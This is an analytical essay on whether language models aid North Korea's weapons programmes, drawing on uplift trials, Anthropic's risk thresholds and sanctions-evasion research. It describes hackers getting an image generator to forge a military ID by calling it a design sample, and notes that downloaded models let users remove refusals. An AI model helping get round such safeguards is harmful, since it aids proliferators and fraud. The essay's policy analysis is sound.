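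## Do language models help North Korea's weapons programmes?

North Korea built nuclear weapons, and missiles to carry them, before useful language models existed. Its most powerful nuclear test was in 2017, the year Google researchers published the network design behind today's models. On 3 October 2026 it launched a "hypersonic" ballistic missile. *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses* (Panda, 2026) describes the missile as apparently the country's most significant new strategic weapon since an intercontinental missile it revealed in 2025. On 14 October it fired missiles from under water for the first time in nearly three years.

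North Korea also has chemical weapons. In 2017, assassins working for the country killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother with the nerve agent VX at an airport in Malaysia. The US government also believes North Korea has a biological weapons programme. A language model therefore can't give the country its first weapon of any of these kinds, but it could help experienced weapons scientists work faster, spend less or attempt something new.

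### Novices and states

Suppose a model raises a lone amateur's chance of making a working weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. This tenfold uplift matters because there are many amateurs. A state that already makes the weapon has a chance close to 1, so the same measure would show almost no uplift even if the model saved its engineers a year of work. Time, cost and quality are better measures for a state, but outsiders can't observe them in a secret programme.

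An amateur has no training, no laboratory and nobody to ask. North Korea has trained staff and laboratories, but sanctions make it hard to buy materials and precision parts, which a chatbot can't supply. Allison and Herzog explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that inspectors have long focused on the production of enriched uranium and plutonium because it requires large plants that are hard to hide. North Korea has had such plants for decades.

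Most published tests measure how much models help amateurs, partly because amateurs are easy to recruit and partly because policymakers worry more about terrorists, who are harder to deter than governments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology work done on computers, had ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program. A similar trial for a state programme would need weapons scientists, who are few and whose governments forbid them to discuss their work.

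### What the trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

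| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The main result is compatible with the model group succeeding at anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, again with a range that includes no effect. Still, at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group had got that far.

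In the trial, models gave useful step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but they often recommended the wrong materials for the task that required designing DNA, and the beginners couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it showed them the hand movements. A trained biologist doesn't need the instructions but can recognise a bad recommendation and ask again. The trial may therefore overstate how much a model would help a state's experts with routine work and understate how much it would help them with design. It also used models about a year and a half older than today's.

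Anthropic's assessments of its own models come closer to a state's situation. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It called the judgement for the earlier Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models, and wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors."

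The last statement is the published finding closest to North Korea's case, but it is hard to check because it gives no figure for the uplift. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's decision depended on tests that take a lot of human work, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 known to MCNAIR dates from May 2026. The tests may therefore be falling behind the models.

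hugobowne, in *CB Threat Models*, a second-hand summary, lists reasons why Anthropic thought the older Mythos Preview couldn't replace experts. The model favoured needlessly complicated plans and was bad at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. AI agents showed a similar weakness in the research experiments of Kirgis and colleagues. But poor judgement matters less to a team that has good judgement of its own. A state's scientists could take ten proposals from a model, discard nine and still have gained something. Whether North Korea wants a new biological or chemical weapon is another question, since it can already deter an invasion with nuclear ones.

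For nuclear weapons, the public evidence is mostly theory. Allison and Herzog argue that models could replace some of the skilled staff a bomb programme needs. They represent the race between would-be nuclear states and inspectors with a simple index:

advantage = ability to hide − ability to detect

Allison and Herzog set the starting values at 20 for hiding and 50 for detection, so inspectors begin 30 points ahead. Hiding then improves smoothly as commercial AI improves, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. They describe the index as a way to structure the argument, not a prediction, and the numbers aren't measurements. The model also has little to do with North Korea, which no longer needs to hide that it is building bombs.

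One objection that applies to North Korea comes from a researcher named Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. One reply is that commercial AI is so common that states probably already have people skilled in using it. North Korea does have such people, but they are mainly its hackers and IT workers. Its weapons scientists may have had much less practice, because the state restricts internet access even for specialists.

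### Help for people who already know how

Language models could speed up plenty of ordinary work in an experienced weapons programme. Missile engineers write software to calculate flight paths, process test measurements and control machine tools. Current models are very good at programming, so they could write this software faster and find errors in old code. They could also help with simulations, which matter more to North Korea because it hasn't tested a nuclear device since 2017.

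Computing power is unlikely to be the main limit on those simulations. The Cray-1 supercomputer that the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos received in 1976 performed at most 160 million operations a second. One of the old gaming cards mentioned in North Korea's research papers is thousands of times faster. Simulations must also be checked against real measurements, which a language model can't produce.

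Translation is a more modest use but perhaps a more valuable one, since most technical literature is in English, Chinese or Russian. The Arms Control Association quotes an early OpenAI finding that one of GPT-4's main risks was its ability to produce public but hard-to-find information, which saves research time. A scientist with poor internet access would save more time than most. North Korea's own chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, translates and answers technical questions, so an engineer at a missile factory could in principle use it.

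Claims that language models help North Korea's weapons programmes are conjecture. No public evidence shows a North Korean weapons scientist using one for simulation, engineering or translation. This lack of evidence is only weak evidence that none do, because weapons laboratories don't publish their working methods and a model on a domestic network leaves no trace abroad.

Espionage against foreign defence organisations is better documented. Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* describes a 2025 attack in which hackers, believed to be from the Kimsuky group, sent a defence agency an email with malicious software and a fake military identity card. They had got an AI image generator to make the card by calling it a design sample. Genians expects the same group to use local models to sort through stolen files. If the hackers used them on stolen weapons designs, AI would be helping the weapons programmes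 quite directly, but this is still a plausible guess.

### Forged papers and front companies

*Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, is the most detailed study of how AI could help North Korea with proliferation financing. The term covers both raising money for weapons of mass destruction and buying what they require. Arnold served on the UN panel that monitored North Korea sanctions, and the US State Department funded the study. Between June and November 2025, he interviewed AI experts, spoke informally with officials and others, and reviewed official reports and published research. He didn't test any models or analyse new data from North Korean networks.

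Arnold distinguishes AI-assisted evasion, in which a model helps with one task, from AI-enabled evasion, in which agents run a whole scheme. All his examples of actual North Korean use are of AI-assisted evasion.

| Use of AI | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|
| False personas, CVs and cover letters for IT workers | Observed; cites Google |
| Live deepfakes in job interviews | Observed; cites Google |
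| Forged bank, identity and shipping papers | AI use observed among other criminals; the North Korean cases don't mention AI |
| Creating and managing many front companies | Foreseen |
| Changing how stolen cryptocurrency moves to avoid detection | Foreseen |
| Choosing false customs labels to suit each port | Foreseen |
| Agents that run a whole evasion scheme | Foreseen |

The study's summary claims more than its evidence supports. It says proliferators "are beginning to use" AI to probe banks' screening systems, but the relevant chapter describes this as a future threat and gives no actual case. The summary also says Iran is developing and deploying AI for sanctions evasion, but the Iranian examples involve cryptocurrency, front companies and mislabelled goods, not AI. Arnold himself quotes the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering,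 which concluded in June 2025 that the evidence was "too nascent to draw conclusions". He also recommends that the MSMT set up a working group on North Korea's use of AI, which would be the right way to get better evidence.

Some of the forecasts are nevertheless convincing because Arnold knows how investigators work. People who run front companies have to complete and renew a lot of paperwork, and their mistakes often give them away. In one case, errors in a ship's registration led the UN panel to evasion networks it hadn't known about. Existing language models can fill in forms consistently, which would deprive investigators of such clues. Arnold also describes Iranian buyers who sent dozens of enquiries to Western manufacturers while pretending to be somewhere else. With a model, one buyer could send thousands, each in good English and suited to the recipient.

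Even with better paperwork, somebody still has to sell the machine tool, ship it and get it across the border. Banks and customs services can also use AI. Arnold cites an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements in which machine learning improved the detection of new patterns of financial crime by 26 per cent. But he notes that privacy laws stop banks in different countries from pooling their records, while a smuggler only needs to learn which transactions get through.

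For now, models probably help the weapons programmes most by bringing in money, through the jobs and thefts that pay for them.

### Artillery games, drones and a torpedo

North Korea also says it puts AI into the weapons themselves. 38 North's survey describes the best-documented project, a battle simulation that two North Korean researchers presented in a domestic journal in 2022. The researchers trained their program by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, and rewarded it for winning the battle, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy, and for how long it survived. They cited a Chinese military scientist's work on simulated air combat.

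The choice of rewards suggests that the researchers had small artillery battles in mind. A program like this plays the same game many thousands of times and gradually learns to choose the moves that scored well. It doesn't need to process language, and it can run on very modest hardware if the game is simple. 38 North calls the simulation embryonic, and the paper doesn't explain what the simulated battlefield contained, so the program is far from being able to advise a general.

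In March 2025 Kim Jong Un watched a test of exploding drones that state media said used AI, and declared that unmanned equipment and AI must have top priority in modernising the armed forces, according to Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*. In September he attended a test of the Kumsong series of attack drones. Yu Yong-weon, a South Korean member of parliament, thought these probably had "rudimentary AI" that recognises the shapes of targets. Lim Eul-chul, a professor at Kyungnam University, suggested in Channels TV's *North Korea’s Kim Oversees Drone Test, Orders AI Development* (2025) that AI could keep a drone flying towards its target when an enemy jams its signals.

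Other analysts are more cautious. Bruce Bennett of RAND told Korea Daily that it was unclear how much of the drones' flying was done by people rather than AI. He also doubted how many North Korea could afford to make, since sanctions cover much of the electronics. 38 North's *Current Status of North Korea’s Drone Program* (2025) notes that state media had shown the smaller drones only in still photographs, and that at least one target vehicle was partly made of wood. Nothing is known about the guidance systems of the larger drones. 38 North still thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the programme as a show, because North Korea has a record of improving weapons that at first looked unimpressive.

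North Korea made further claims about AI in its weapons in October 2026. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, said the missiles tested on 3 October had used AI, and Aviation Week's *North Korea Claims 'AI-Enabled' Hypersonic Missile Capability* (2026) reports that the AI supposedly altered the missiles' path at low altitude. Two weeks later, state media announced a fast torpedo, Zam-2.0, and said it uses AI to detect and steer towards targets. They didn't explain what they meant by AI, according to *North Korea says it tested new torpedo system with AI capabilities* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Some experts told the Associated Press that North Korea was probably improving its guidance software, but they doubted that its weapons could choose targets by themselves.

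A missile can change course without what most people would now call AI. The American Pershing II, which entered service in 1983, used the computers of the time to steer its warhead by comparing radar images of the ground with a stored map. North Korea could call similar software AI without the claim being plainly false.

None of these weapons is likely to contain a language model. A drone diving at 200 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres a second, so its software has to process each camera image in a small fraction of a second, on a battery-powered chip. A network with a few million weights can do this if trained on enough pictures of tanks. The Qualcomm chips and lightweight methods that the South Korean institute INSS found in North Korean research suit this work. Better language models could help the designers write the software, but restricting access to the models would do little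 to stop the drones.

### What safeguards can block

AI companies try to keep their models from helping with weapons by training them to refuse dangerous requests, adding classifiers that block worrying questions and answers, and limiting who can use the most capable versions. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. In 2025 the company worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons on a classifier for nuclear questions, which was about 96 per cent accurate in early tests.

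These measures also restrict honest users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because skilled people who want to cause harm can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. It adds that access to frontier models could speed up the chemical and biological weapons programmes that several states probably have. Such a broad block is hard to get round, but it also shuts out students and medical researchers.

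The safeguards are weakest against the engineering help that an experienced programme needs most. A classifier can detect a question about how to make a nerve agent, but North Korea already knows how to make one. Engineers everywhere ask about heat flow, metal fatigue and bugs in control programs, so a classifier can't detect when such a question is for a weapon. A company could block these questions only by refusing to help with engineering.

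Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid the remaining safeguards, because the classifiers don't come with the model and the user can train away its refusals. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores the same as Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's general index. Fable 5.1 is newer than Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Kimi's knowledge of chemistry and biology matches its general ability, North Korea can already download a model that would give its scientists similar help. A general index is poor evidence of that knowledge, so someone would have to test the model on those subjects.

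Developers of open-weight models can leave dangerous material out of the training text, a precaution that still works after the model is downloaded. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that models trained this way still lacked knowledge of sensitive biology even after a good deal of further training. The models could use such information, however, when a user supplied it with the question. The precaution is therefore less effective against a state weapons laboratory, which has its own documents, than against an amateur, who may not have them.
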